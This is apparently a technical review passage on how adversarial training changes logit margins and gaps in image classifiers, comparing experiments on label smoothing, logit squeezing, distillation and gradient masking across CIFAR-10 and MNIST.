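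Adversarial training also changes which images have large gaps, which uniformly shrinking the logits would not do. Seguin and colleagues ranked the images in each CIFAR-10 class by the network's confidence and compared the rankings of different networks. Between a standard and an adversarially trained network, 11.8% of images differed in rank by more than half the length of the list, compared with about 1.1% between two adversarially trained networks. The 11.8% is large, since two unrelated rankings would give 25%. They measured confidence by softmax probability, but using logits gave similar results. Among frog images, the adversarially trained networks were most confident about frogs with a clear outline on a plain background, while the standard networks were also confident about many cluttered scenes.

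### Training images late in training

The CIFAR results above come from epoch 40 of 200. Seguin and colleagues chose that checkpoint because they wanted to train a second network to copy the first one's logits, and copies of the epoch-40 network had the best balance of clean and robust accuracy. Later checkpoints give different results, at least on the training images.

Under standard training, the gaps on training images quickly grow into the symmetric hump. Under adversarial training, they stay small and skewed for about the first hundred epochs. At epoch 100, the schedule cuts the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, to a tenth of its value. The gaps on training images then grow until their distribution looks very much like the standard network's. On test images, the adversarially trained network's gaps keep a skewed distribution with a low average, and the network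 is still robust.

A histogram of training images from epoch 200 would therefore suggest that adversarial training hardly affects the gaps, while one from epoch 40 would suggest a drastic effect. Both histograms would be accurate for the training set, but neither alone would show what happens on new images.

The split fits a known problem called robust overfitting. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) describes how robust accuracy on test images peaks at some epoch and then declines, while robust error on training images continues to fall. The problem is worse with larger budgets and fairly mild at 2/255. If overfitting causes the separation between the two sets of gaps, a network trained at 2/255 should show a smaller separation than the one at 8/255 that Seguin and colleagues examined, which would be easy to test.

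The copying experiment gives some indirect support. The second network learned only from the first one's logits on unaltered training images. When the first network came from epoch 20, the copy's robust accuracy on test images was nearly 40%. When it came from epoch 200, the copy's was zero, even though the original was still robust. The training-set logits had clearly changed, and Seguin and colleagues suspect that the larger gaps were the cause. I treat this as only suggestive, because the relative order of the wrong classes may have changed too, and their other experiments show that this order strongly affects the copy.

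### Easy and hard examples

Kanai and colleagues also plot their histograms from the training set, mostly at epoch 200. On CIFAR-10, the standard network's margins have one peak and the adversarially trained network's have two. One of those two peaks consists of what Kanai and colleagues call easy examples, which have large positive margins. The other is near zero and consists of hard examples, some of which the network misclassifies.

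So at this stage adversarial training hasn't pushed all the training margins toward zero. It has left one group there. The averages agree with this:

| Dataset and network | Average logit margin, attacked training images |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 type | 3.66 |
| CIFAR-10, wider network | 6.96 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 type | 2.41 |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 type | 7.55 |

SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers. These averages are for images that PGD has already altered to hurt the network, so the margins on the same images before the attack should generally be larger still. That matches the growth of training-set gaps after epoch 100 in the other paper, from a different group's code and a slightly different version of ResNet-18. (The 81.6% clean accuracy in the first table belongs to the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy, which need not be the one at epoch 200.)

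The number of peaks and the distance between them depend on how the network is trained. On SVHN there were two peaks at epoch 100 but only one at epoch 200. The network may have eventually learned most of its hard examples, so that the two groups merged, but Kanai and colleagues don't test this directly. On CIFAR-10, the peaks were closer together with TRADES, a variant that trains on the unaltered images and adds a penalty when an attack changes the network's output probabilities.

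Their histograms show each network's margins on the kind of images it was trained on, which means unaltered images for the standard network and attacked images for the adversarially trained ones. This is reasonable for their purpose, which was to compare several kinds of adversarial training with one another. But the standard histogram differs from the others both because adversarial training changes the network and because the attack lowers the margins.

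The claim that adversarial training pushes margins toward zero applies only to unaltered images. The attack could make the margin negative on every test image that the standard ResNet-18 of Seguin and colleagues had classified correctly, but the adversarially trained network kept a positive margin on 41.5% of test images. On at least those images, adversarial training raised the margin after an attack.

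### Does lower accuracy explain the small gaps?

The cluster of margins near zero might be a side effect of lower accuracy, because adversarially trained networks usually misclassify more clean images, and networks tend to have smaller margins where their confidence is low. This is a serious concern for the CIFAR-10 histogram at epoch 40, where the adversarially trained network misclassifies 26% of test images and the standard one 5.5%. The adversarially trained network also still misclassifies 19.6% of its own training images.

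A histogram of top-two gaps hides mistakes, because the gap is never negative and wrong predictions appear to the right of zero along with the correct ones. Suppose the logits are 5, 4.5 and 0 and the third class is correct. The logit margin is −5, a bad mistake, but the top-two gap is 0.5, so the image appears near zero. The top-two gap of a wrong prediction is never larger than the absolute value of its margin, so a gap histogram places mistakes at least as close to zero as a margin histogram does. *Notes on Margin Training and Margin p-Values for Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2019) plots the same images both ways, and some margins are negative when computed with the true labels but none are when computed with the classifier's own decisions.

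Mistakes could then account for a good part of the peak at zero, but they cannot easily explain the lack of large gaps. If few of the gaps are above five overall, then few are above five among the 74% of images that the network classifies correctly. In Ullah and Khojasteh's standard CIFAR-10 network, more than half of all gaps were above 14.

A network can misclassify more than a quarter of images without nearly all of its gaps falling below five. The standard CIFAR-100 network in the same measurements was right on only 71.23% of images, slightly less often than the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, but its median gap was still 5.5. The comparison between the two networks is imperfect, since CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10 and the logit scales may differ.

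MNIST is the best case for testing whether lower accuracy explains the smaller gaps, because the adversarially trained network there still classifies 98.8% of test images correctly. Shafahi and colleagues found that the gaps had shrunk even on MNIST. They also plotted the correct class's logit minus a rival's, which is negative when the rival's logit is larger. I think lower accuracy is very unlikely to be the whole explanation, but how much it contributes on CIFAR-10 is uncertain.

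A better test would compare a standard and an adversarially trained network with the same clean accuracy and the same architecture. The architecture matters because part of the usual accuracy difference is not due to adversarial training. In all four groups of models Bunzel compared, robust models trailed standard models of the same architecture by less than they trailed the best standard model. Seguin and colleagues did use the same architecture and settings for both networks, but the accuracies still differed by 20.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10. Separating correct from incorrect predictions in the histogram would also help, and would require only the labels.

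### Results that seem to show larger margins

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes adversarial training as a way to enlarge margins on clean images, which contradicts the histograms. The paper's evidence is a detector for attacked inputs. An attacker with a small budget can't move an image far past the decision boundary, so a successful adversarial example should have a small top-two gap. The detector rejects any input whose gap is below a threshold, which increases with the budget and with how quickly the network's outputs change around the input.

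On a standard CIFAR-10 network, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the simpler of Zhang and colleagues' two detectors wrongly rejected 92.7% of clean images. After adversarial training with the same budget, it rejected 29.8%. They conclude that the margins had grown. Larger margins would reduce false alarms, but so would a lower threshold. If the gap on an image fell from 10 to 2 while the threshold fell from 20 to 1, the detector would reject the image before adversarial training and accept it afterwards, even though the gap had shrunk.

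The fall in false alarms therefore shows that gaps grew relative to how fast the outputs change. This is much closer to a result about input distance than about logits, and it is compatible with the shrinking gaps that Shafahi and colleagues measured. The two experiments also used different norms and networks, so their margins may really have differed, but the false-alarm rate can't establish that.

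Other apparent contradictions arise only because papers use "margin" to mean different things. *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (2020) uses it for a distance in input space. Its appendix on the "margin distribution for adversarially trained networks" reports much larger margins than after standard training. The paper measures these distances separately along different kinds of image pattern, from smooth shading to fine detail, and finds the greatest increase for fine detail.

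### Newer robust networks

The direct comparisons of logit gaps are four to seven years old and used small images and mostly small networks. There appear to be no comparable histograms for the robust models of 2025 and 2026. The closest work is from 2024, when Ngnawé and colleagues plotted the distribution of logit margins for each CIFAR-10 class in two adversarially trained models, but included no standard models for comparison. Robustness differed considerably between classes. In one of the models, the logit margins reflected those differences well, so a single histogram over all classes would combine several distinct distributions.

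This missing evidence matters because robust classifiers have become much more accurate. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's collection classifies 93.6% of clean images correctly, close to the 94.5% of the standard ResNet-18 whose gaps formed a hump far from zero. A histogram of that model's gaps would show whether the peak at zero remains when almost all the predictions are right. The MNIST result suggests that the gaps would still be smaller than a standard network's, but MNIST digits are easy to tell apart, so the result is weak evidence of where the peak would be on photographs.

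## Why do the margins shrink?

Cross-entropy is lowest when a classifier's confidence matches how often it is right. A classifier is right less often under attack, so adversarial training lowers its confidence, and this alone keeps the logits small. Adversarial training also makes the network rely less on input details that an attacker can easily change, and those details can supply much of a standard network's margin.

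### Standard training favours ever larger logits

With two classes, the cross-entropy loss on an example with logit margin m is ln(1 + e^(−m)). Once the classifier gets every training example right, all the margins are positive, so doubling every logit lowers the loss on every example. Doubling them again lowers it further, so no finite scale minimizes the loss.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that when a linear classifier can separate its training data, continued gradient descent drives the loss toward zero while the weights and every margin grow without limit. This growth is proportional to the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from a thousand steps to a million only about doubles the margins. The direction of the weights approaches that of the support vector machine, so the boundary stabilizes even though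 the logits keep growing. *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2019) extends the result to deep networks whose outputs scale with a fixed power of their weights.

Real training runs stop after a limited number of steps and usually include weight decay, a small penalty on large weights, so the margins end up large but finite. Seguin and colleagues used the same amount of weight decay for standard and adversarial training, so it doesn't explain why adversarial training gave smaller margins in their experiments.

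### Errors under attack limit the scale

Adversarial training applies the same loss to attacked margins, some of which are negative. An example with an attacked margin of −3 has a loss of 3.05. Doubling the logits makes the margin −6 and the loss 6.00. Larger logits therefore lower the loss on examples that survive the attack and raise it on the others. The decrease is limited because a loss can't go below zero, but the increase keeps growing in proportion to the logits.

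As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that every attacked example has a margin of either +c, when the classifier withstands the attack, or −c, when it doesn't. Changing the scale of the logits changes c. The average loss is then:

| c | 55% correct under attack | 99% correct | 100% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.688 | 0.600 | 0.598 |
| 2 | 1.027 | 0.147 | 0.127 |
| 4.6 | 2.080 | 0.056 | 0.010 |
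| 10 | 4.500 | 0.100 | 0.00005 |

If p is the share of correct examples, the average loss is p·ln(1 + e^(−c)) + (1 − p)·ln(1 + e^c). Setting its derivative to zero gives

c = ln( p / (1 − p) ).

At 55% correct, the best c is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. At 99% it is about 4.6, and at 100% there is no best value. With the best c, the softmax probability of the predicted class is exactly p, so a classifier that is right 55% of the time is 55% confident. Shafahi and colleagues likewise explain the smaller gaps as a reflection of lower certainty, since accuracy falls under attack.

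Uncertain labels would shrink margins in much the same way as a classifier's inability to tell which attacked examples it will get wrong. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) compares adversarial training on ordinary labels with training on the probabilities that another network assigns. With ordinary labels, the loss on a single attacked example approaches its minimum only as the margin goes to infinity. With probabilities as targets, the loss is lowest when the difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of their target probabilities. For targets of 0.55 and 0.45, that difference is again 0.2.

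*Learning with a Strong Adversary* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2015) proves a version of the finite-scale argument that doesn't need equal margins. The proof is for logistic regression, a linear classifier with this loss, and a budget so large that no flat boundary can separate the attacked examples of the two classes. At least one example then has a negative attacked margin, whatever direction the weights point in. Scaling up the weights without limit drives the loss on that example to infinity, whereas setting all the weights to zero gives a loss of only ln 2 ≈ 0.69 per example. The best weights must therefore be finite.

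This argument doesn't hold if a flat boundary can still separate the attacked examples. The weights then grow without limit, as in standard training. *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training* (2020) describes the separable and non-separable cases as two regimes, and which one applies depends partly on the amount of training data. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) proves that in the separable case, gradient descent with any constant step size approaches the direction with the largest attacked margin. It also proves that convergence can be extremely slow. For any budget and any number of steps, there is a separable dataset on which the loss stays above a fixed positive value. A realistic training run may therefore not give attacked examples large margins, even when a classifier could separate them.

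The exception fits what Seguin and colleagues observed on training images. At epoch 40, their CIFAR-10 network misclassifies 19.6% of unaltered training images. Its error rate under attack must be at least that high, since the attacker can leave those images unchanged. In the illustration above, an error rate of 19.6% would limit c to about 1.4. Later in training, as the network fits more of the attacked training images, the limit rises and the gaps on those images grow.

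The gaps on test images stay small, however, and the finite-scale argument alone doesn't explain this. If the network had only scaled up all its logits, the test gaps would have grown by the same factor. The late growth in the training gaps must come largely from the network learning particular training images, which would not widen the gaps on new ones.

The explanation so far concerns attacked margins, but the histograms of test images show clean margins, which are larger. For a linear classifier, the difference is exactly ε‖w‖₁, which is 11 in the earlier example with weights (4, 40) and a budget of 0.25. Small attacked margins therefore lead to small clean margins only if the slope is also small.

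### Reducing the slope also reduces the margin

Rescaling can't help much when a classifier fails on nearly every attacked example. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of unaltered images and 99% of images attacked with a budget of 0.25. The average attacked margin of such a classifier is almost certainly negative. If so, its best scale is zero, which gives both classes a probability of one half. To do better, training has to change the direction of the weights as well as their size.

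Putting the linear worst-case margin into the logistic loss shows which direction it favours. In the version that Goodfellow and colleagues derived, adversarial training minimises the average of

ln(1 + e^(−(m(x) − ε‖w‖₁))).

Larger weights can raise m(x), but they always raise ε‖w‖₁, the amount that the attacker can take away. For the input (1, 0.1) and a budget of 0.25, the two classifiers in the earlier linear example compare as follows:

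| | Weights (4, 40) | Weights (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean margin | 8 | 2 |
| Standard loss | 0.0003 | 0.127 |
| Attacked margin | −3 | 1.5 |
| Adversarial loss | 3.05 | 0.20 |

The first classifier has lower standard loss, but the second has lower adversarial loss. The second classifier's margin is 1/4 of the first's and its slope is 1/22, so its input distance is 5.5 times as large. The margin falls because the weight on the second input value contributed half of the first classifier's margin and most of its slope.

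Under attack, each unit of that weight lowers the margin by 0.15, because it adds 0.1 to the clean margin but lets the attacker remove 0.25. A unit of weight on the first value adds 1 and lets the attacker remove 0.25, so it raises the margin by 0.75. Over the whole training set, a weight helps only if its input value favours the correct class by more than ε on average, with examples that have low attacked margins counting more.

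In an image, many weak clues can add up to a large margin. If 1,000 input values each favour the correct class by 0.01 and each has a weight of 1, together they add 10 to the margin. An attacker who can change each value by up to 8/255 can shift that total by about 31. These clues help a standard classifier, but an adversarially trained one does better without them, even though dropping them shrinks its clean margin.

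The penalty on weights doesn't by itself limit how large they get. On this single input, changing the weights from (2, 0) to (20, 0) would raise the attacked margin from 1.5 to 15 and lower the loss. The budget determines which input values are worth using, and errors on other attacked examples determine how large the remaining weights should be.

Goodfellow and colleagues compare the penalty with L1 weight decay, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ directly to the loss. Weight decay has the same effect at every margin, whereas a penalty inside the logarithm matters less as the attacked margin grows. When the attacked margin is −3, a small increase in ε‖w‖₁ raises the loss by 95% of that increase. The figure falls to 18% at a margin of 1.5 and below 0.01% at 10. In their MNIST experiments with small neural networks, adversarial training worked well with a budget of 0.25, but L1 weight decay on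 the first layer with a coefficient of 0.0025 left more than 5% of the training images misclassified. They also warn that if a model fits its data poorly, the penalty doesn't shrink and makes the fit worse.

Deep networks have no exact formula like this, but for small changes to the input, the gradient gap can take the place of ‖w‖₁. Shafahi and colleagues found that adversarial training on MNIST and CIFAR-10 reduced the logit gaps but reduced the gradient gaps much further. The ratio of logit gap to gradient gap, which estimates the input distance, therefore rose. The gradient gaps fell mostly because the gradients became smaller, and slightly because the gradients of different classes became more alike.

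Some of the shrinkage in the margins is unrelated to robustness, because scaling down all the logits by the same factor doesn't move the decision boundaries. The estimated boundary moves away from the image only because the gradient gap shrinks by a larger factor than the margins do. Shafahi and colleagues suspected that smaller logits might cause smaller gradients, and tested this by directly penalising large logits during training.

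### An analytical model, and a problem with it

Seguin and colleagues went further and argued that large gaps themselves make a network vulnerable. They support this with a model that predicts how much an attack reduces the gap on a correctly classified image. It replaces the network by something simpler in three steps:

1. Keep each training image's largest logit and replace the others with values that minimise the cross-entropy loss. This assumes that the largest logit is much bigger than the rest. On a correctly classified image, all the other logits become equal.
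2. Attack the image with a single gradient step, and assume that the logits respond in proportion to its size.
3. Estimate that response by treating the map from inputs to logits as a regularised linear regression on the training data.

They then give all correctly classified training images the same gap G and all misclassified ones the same gap H. If e is the training error rate, the predicted change in the gap is

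−[ (1 − e)·A·G² + e·B·H² ] − (a further term that grows with e and H),

where A and B are positive and grow with the size of the attack. When the network makes almost no training errors, this is about −A·G². With A = 0.1, a value chosen only for illustration, a gap of 2 would lose 0.4 and remain positive. A gap of 12 would lose 14.4, and the prediction would change.

Under this model, a network with large gaps and no training errors is fragile, and smaller gaps with some training errors make it more robust. This matches the broad contrast between their two networks, but the formula's use of the squared gap can't be right in general. Dividing a standard network's logits by four leaves its predictions under attack unchanged. But it reduces the gap from 12 to 3, and the formula with the same A then gives a loss of only 0.9, as if the network had become robust.

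The formula can fit both versions of the network only if A changes with the scale of the logits, but Seguin and colleagues describe A as depending only on the training inputs. The attack in step 2 divides the gradient by its length, which does change with the scale. If the formula accounted for this, the loss would grow in proportion to the gap when the logits are rescaled, instead of with its square. The model may still be informative about networks that differ in more than scale, but it doesn't establish that large gaps cause vulnerability.

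A second piece of apparent support is also weak. The model has a solution for misclassified images only if their largest logit is above about 3.5, and the largest logits of the real robust network average close to 3.5. But the first number is a minimum for misclassified images and the second is an average over images in general, so the model doesn't predict that they agree.

Their copying experiments are more informative because they hold the gaps fixed. In these experiments, they trained a second network to reproduce the adversarially trained network's logits on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, after changing which class each logit belonged to.

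| Logits that the second network learned from | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 75.2% | 30.4% |
| Largest logit kept in place, the others shuffled | 77.6% | 13.3% |
| The same, with the first network's mistakes corrected | 92.1% | 0.1% |
| Classes put in the order that a standard network gives them | 87.9% | 0.0% |

To correct a mistake, they swapped the logit of the predicted class with that of the correct class. All four versions therefore have the same values for each image, and so the same top-two gaps, but the robust accuracy of the networks trained on them ranges from 30.4% to zero. Small gaps in the training targets are not enough to make a network robust. Robustness depends on which classes the network treats as similar, including the classes it confuses on its own training images. The second networks may not have reproduced the gaps equally well on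 test images, so the experiment is weaker evidence about the gaps they ended up with.

### Lower accuracy, limited capacity and fragile features

Of the other possible causes, lower clean accuracy is the easiest to separate from the effect of the attack. The small gaps on MNIST make it unlikely to be the whole explanation. Shafahi and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks also classify all of their unaltered training images correctly, so errors on those images can't have limited the scale of the logits, although errors on attacked images could have. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) treats lower accuracy and lower confidence as two negative effects of the same trade-off, and gives a theorem that adversarial training spreads the output probabilities more evenly.

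Limited capacity means that a network is too small to fit the attacked training images. Under the finite-scale argument, this would shrink the margins, because a network that fails on more attacked images has a lower best scale. Kanai and colleagues trained two sizes of network on CIFAR-10. The larger one was more accurate on both clean test images (85.6% against 81.6%) and attacked ones (51.9% against 48.0%). If it also failed on fewer attacked training images, it should have larger margins under the same argument. Comparing the margins directly would not be conclusive, because the two networks may differ in the natural scale of their logits.

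The absolute size of the margins after adversarial training also depends on the loss function, even when the attack, data and network are the same. Kanai and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with a loss that treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. At the end of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the average margin was 1.87 times as large as with cross-entropy. Cross-entropy depends only on the differences between logits, whereas the other loss keeps pushing the correct logit up and each wrong one down separately. Their simplified analysis predicts that this eventually doubles the margin.

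The loss of fragile features, the weak clues in the linear example, is the hardest explanation to assess. It would account for the slope falling more than the margin, which lower accuracy and a smaller scale can't explain. Seguin and colleagues also found that images with similar logits in an adversarially trained network resemble each other in colour and shape, while in a standard network they mostly just belong to the same class. This suggests that the two networks use different features, but it doesn't show how much of the standard network's margin came from features that adversarial training removed.

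The effects of capacity and fragile features are also hard to tell apart, because a larger network could both fit more attacked images and find sturdier features. An experiment could separate them by training networks of several sizes, stopping each at the same accuracy on attacked training images, and comparing their margins and gradient gaps on test images. If capacity matters only through errors under attack, the margins should be about the same across sizes.

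## What happens when training changes the margins on purpose?

Adversarially trained networks have small margins and resist attacks, but that doesn't show that the small margins cause the resistance. Experiments that change the margins by other means are a better test. If small margins make a network robust, any training that shrinks them should help, even without attacked images. However, the linear estimate of an input's distance to the decision boundary is the logit gap divided by the gradient gap. By that estimate, shrinking only the logit gap brings the boundary closer, and shrinking both gaps by the same factor leaves the distance unchanged. The boundary moves away only if the gradient gap shrinks by a larger factor than the logit gap.

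### Shrinking the logits directly

Label smoothing shrinks the logits by changing the training labels. Cross-entropy normally compares the network's probabilities with a target of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Label smoothing subtracts α from the correct class's target and spreads it evenly over all K classes, including the correct one. With ten classes and α = 0.1, the correct class gets a target of 0.91 and each other class gets 0.01.

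Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, rewrote the smoothed loss in terms of M_i, the correct class's logit minus the logit of wrong class i:

loss = ln(1 + Σ e^(−M_i)) + (α/K)·Σ M_i,

where both sums run over the wrong classes. The first term is ordinary cross-entropy, which falls as the gaps grow but by less and less. The second term rises in proportion to the gaps, so the total loss is lowest at a finite gap. If all the gaps are equal, setting the derivative to zero gives

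M = ln(1 + K(1 − α)/α).

For ten classes, the formula gives 4.5 at α = 0.1 and 0.75 at α = 0.9. Fu and colleagues measured similar logit ranges in trained networks, about 5 at α = 0.1 and 0.8 at α = 0.9, compared with 20 without smoothing.

The share α can be split unevenly among the classes. Goibert and Dohmatob (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing*, proved that any split gives a loss equal to cross-entropy plus a penalty on logit gaps. If the whole share goes to the highest-scoring wrong class, the penalty is α times the logit margin. They reported that smoothing improved robustness against several attacks, all older than AutoAttack.

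Logit squeezing leaves the labels unchanged and adds β times the norm of the logits to the loss. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) introduced it after testing a penalty on the differences between the logits of different clean images. That penalty seemed to improve robustness, perhaps because it kept the logits small, and the paper used logit squeezing to test this explanation directly.

A network can reduce either kind of penalty by scaling down all its logits, without becoming more robust. Smaller logits can help only if training also changes how the logits respond to the input.

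Shafahi and colleagues tested both methods on MNIST with a budget of 0.3, alone and with Gaussian noise. The noise adds a random amount, with standard deviation σ, to every pixel of each training image. In the table, the networks without adversarial training all trained for 400,000 steps, and the attack is 40-step PGD on the cross-entropy loss.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
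| Label smoothing alone (α = 0.95) | 99.21% | 0.00% |
| Logit squeezing alone (β = 2) | 64.14% | 0.00% |
| Noise alone (σ = 0.5) | 99.2% | about 12% |
| Label smoothing and noise (α = 0.95, σ = 0.5) | 99.23% | 74.15% |
| Logit squeezing and noise (β = 2, σ = 0.5) | 99.21% | 79.13% |
| Adversarial training | 98.8% | 93.20% |

Neither method worked alone. Label smoothing shrank the gradient gap, but Shafahi and colleagues found that the logit gap also collapsed, which cancelled the benefit. Adding noise reduced the gradient gap much further by making the gradients both smaller and more alike.

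By contrast, squeezing combined with noise reduced the gradient gap but increased the logit gap. This network was the second best in the table, after adversarial training, and its apparent robustness came partly from larger logit gaps. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that small gaps are the cause.

On CIFAR-10, one network trained by squeezing with noise scored 52.3% under a 20-step PGD attack with a budget of 8/255, while the adversarially trained network scored 45.8%. The squeezed network was also more accurate on clean images, at 90.5% against 87.3%, and took much less compute to train. But when Shafahi and colleagues increased the attack to 1,000 steps, the squeezed network's accuracy fell to 40.9%, and they accept that it is less robust than the adversarially trained network against attacks this strong.

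### Stronger attacks on these networks

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, had already attacked squeezed networks much harder. They trained their own networks with squeezing and Gaussian noise, then varied PGD's step size and the numbers of steps and random starting points. Their strongest attack used 10,000 starting points per image on MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, and 100 on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 16/255.

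| Training | MNIST, default PGD | MNIST, strongest PGD | CIFAR-10, default PGD | CIFAR-10, strongest PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit squeezing and noise | 70.6% | 5.0% | 27.0% | 1.7% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 88.0% | 16.0% | 6.7% |

Squeezing appears better than adversarial training under the default attack on CIFAR-10 but is worse under the strongest attack. Mosbach and colleagues plotted the loss around individual images and found that squeezing can create many local peaks. PGD climbs the nearest peak and stops there, even if a higher one within the budget would change the prediction. More starting points and larger steps give it a better chance of finding the higher peak. This is a form of gradient masking, in which adversarial examples exist but the gradients don't lead the attack to them.

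Mosbach and colleagues didn't test the networks of Shafahi and colleagues, whose paper came out later, but the MNIST recipes are very close. With a squeezing weight and noise level of 0.5 each, Shafahi and colleagues measured 72.4% under 40-step PGD, nearly the same as the 70.6% that Mosbach and colleagues saw fall to 5.0% under a stronger attack. The MNIST networks of Shafahi and colleagues would probably do about as badly against that attack. The CIFAR-10 comparison is looser because Mosbach and colleagues used twice the budget and a smaller network, so it is unclear how far the 40.9% would drop.

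In the clearest result, Fu and colleagues used label smoothing without noise to train a CIFAR-10 network that had tiny margins and almost no robustness. They set α = 0.9, which limits the logits to a range of less than 1, and attacked the network with a budget of 8/255. It classified 94.7% of clean images correctly and 74.8% under 20-step PGD, but only 0.15% under ODI, an attack that picks starting points that spread the network's outputs as widely as possible. Switching from PGD to ODI lowered an adversarially trained network's accuracy only from 51.2% to 49.1%.

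The initial 74.8% also shows how misleading a weak attack can be. Most of the attacks Goibert and Dohmatob used similarly follow the gradient from the image, so their results give little evidence of real robustness. On the smoothed network of Fu and colleagues, PGD's starting point mattered far more than its loss. Changing the loss from cross-entropy to the logit margin barely helped, and the network still scored 74.1%.

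Adversarial logit pairing is related to squeezing, but it penalises the difference between the network's logits for an image and for an attacked version of it. *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* (2019) shows that pairing also limits the size of the logits, since scaling all of them down reduces the difference.

In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) attacked a publicly released ImageNet network trained with pairing. The developers had reported 27.9% accuracy against attacks that try to make the network predict a particular wrong class, with a budget of 16/255. When Engstrom and colleagues ran PGD for up to 1,000 steps instead of the default 20, accuracy fell to 0.6%. The developers replied that their figure came from other networks, which they had not released.

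On MNIST, however, pairing worked. Mosbach and colleagues measured 88.9% accuracy under their strongest attack, about the same as for adversarial training, even when the ordinary part of the loss used only clean images. Squeezing limits the logits on the training images, whereas pairing also limits how far an attack can move them. The MNIST result suggests that limiting this movement is what helps, although the ImageNet network shows that pairing doesn't reliably do so.

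Label smoothing can still help when added to adversarial training. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) cites evidence that a moderate amount improves robustness and too much reduces it. It also uses a purpose-built training method to show that smoothing can mask gradients. *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) notes that logit squeezing helps slightly against attacks that don't use gradients, a benefit that gradient masking can't explain. Neither finding comes close to showing that small logits can replace training on attacked images.

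### Copying a robust network's logits

Smoothing and squeezing control the size of the logits but not which wrong classes score highly on each image. Distillation controls both by training a second network to reproduce the logits of an adversarially trained one. Seguin and colleagues trained such a copy only on unaltered images, and it reached 30.4% robust accuracy. Copies whose targets had the same gaps between logits but a different class order lost most or all of that robustness.

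Seguin and colleagues also measured how much of the class order the copy needs. They kept the k largest logits for each image in place and shuffled the rest. Keeping the top three preserved almost 80% of the ordinary copy's robust accuracy, but coming within 1% of it required keeping the top seven. The logits of unlikely classes therefore contain some of the information the copy needs. They may reflect which classes the robust network treats as similar, and so which details of an image it uses.

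The different targets affected the copies' early layers as well as their outputs. In the non-robust copies, attacked versions of an image spread over a larger region from the first few layers onwards, much as in a standard network. Since the early layers determine how far a change in the pixels moves the features, this fits the view that robustness depends on the network's slope.

A copy trained to match the original's probabilities also has a finite target for its margins. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* gives the gradient of the loss with respect to each logit as the copy's probability for that class minus the original's, so training stops pushing the logits apart once the probabilities match. Label smoothing also sets a finite target, but uses the same one for every image and every wrong class.

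The paper then compares two ways of using these targets on CIFAR-10. In both, the copy learns to match the probabilities that the original gives to the clean image. During training, one copy takes the clean image as input, and the other takes an attacked version.

| Network | Clean accuracy, ε = 8/255 | AutoAttack, ε = 8/255 | AutoAttack, ε = 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, adversarially trained | 78.95% | 42.48% | 72.41% |
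| Copy that sees clean images | 81.32% | 0.52% | 30.72% |
| Copy that sees attacked images | 77.08% | 41.64% | 73.62% |

Both copies had target margins from the same source, but only the one trained on attacked images matched the original's robustness. Having the right margin on the unattacked image added very little robustness at the larger budget. The copy had to keep that margin throughout the region the attacker could reach, which requires the margin to have a gentle slope.

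The 0.52% is hard to reconcile with the 30.4% that Seguin and colleagues obtained, since their copy also saw only clean images. One likely reason is that the copies had to match different quantities. Seguin and colleagues used the absolute differences between logits, which they found consistently transferred more robustness than other losses. A loss on probabilities is barely affected by unlikely classes, because their probabilities are all close to zero, but the shuffling experiment shows that the logits of those classes matter. The networks also had different architectures, and Seguin and colleagues chose an early checkpoint of the original because late ones transferred no robustness. So robustness can transfer through clean images, but only under favourable conditions.

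### Giving more weight to examples near the boundary

Other methods keep the attacked images and change how much weight each one gets. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020), or GAIRAT, reports that even large networks struggle to fit all the attacked training images. It therefore gives more weight to images near the decision boundary, which are easier to attack, and less to those far away.

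GAIRAT measures closeness by κ, the smallest number of PGD steps that makes the network misclassify the image. If training uses at most T steps, the weight is

w = ½·[1 + tanh(λ + 5(1 − 2κ/T))],

where λ is a setting that shifts the weights up or down. With λ = 0 and T = 10, an image that falls after three steps has a weight of 0.98, one that falls after seven has 0.02, and one that survives all ten has 0.00005. Training then rescales the weights to a fixed total, so giving more to one image takes some away from others.

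Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, point out that κ takes only a few values and depends on the path of the attack. In one case, PGD got stuck and failed to change the prediction in 50 steps, while a modified version succeeded after about 15. GAIRAT would have treated that image as safe. Their own method, MAIL, replaces κ with the probability margin PM, usually measured on the attacked image:

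w = 1 / (1 + e^(γ(PM − β))).

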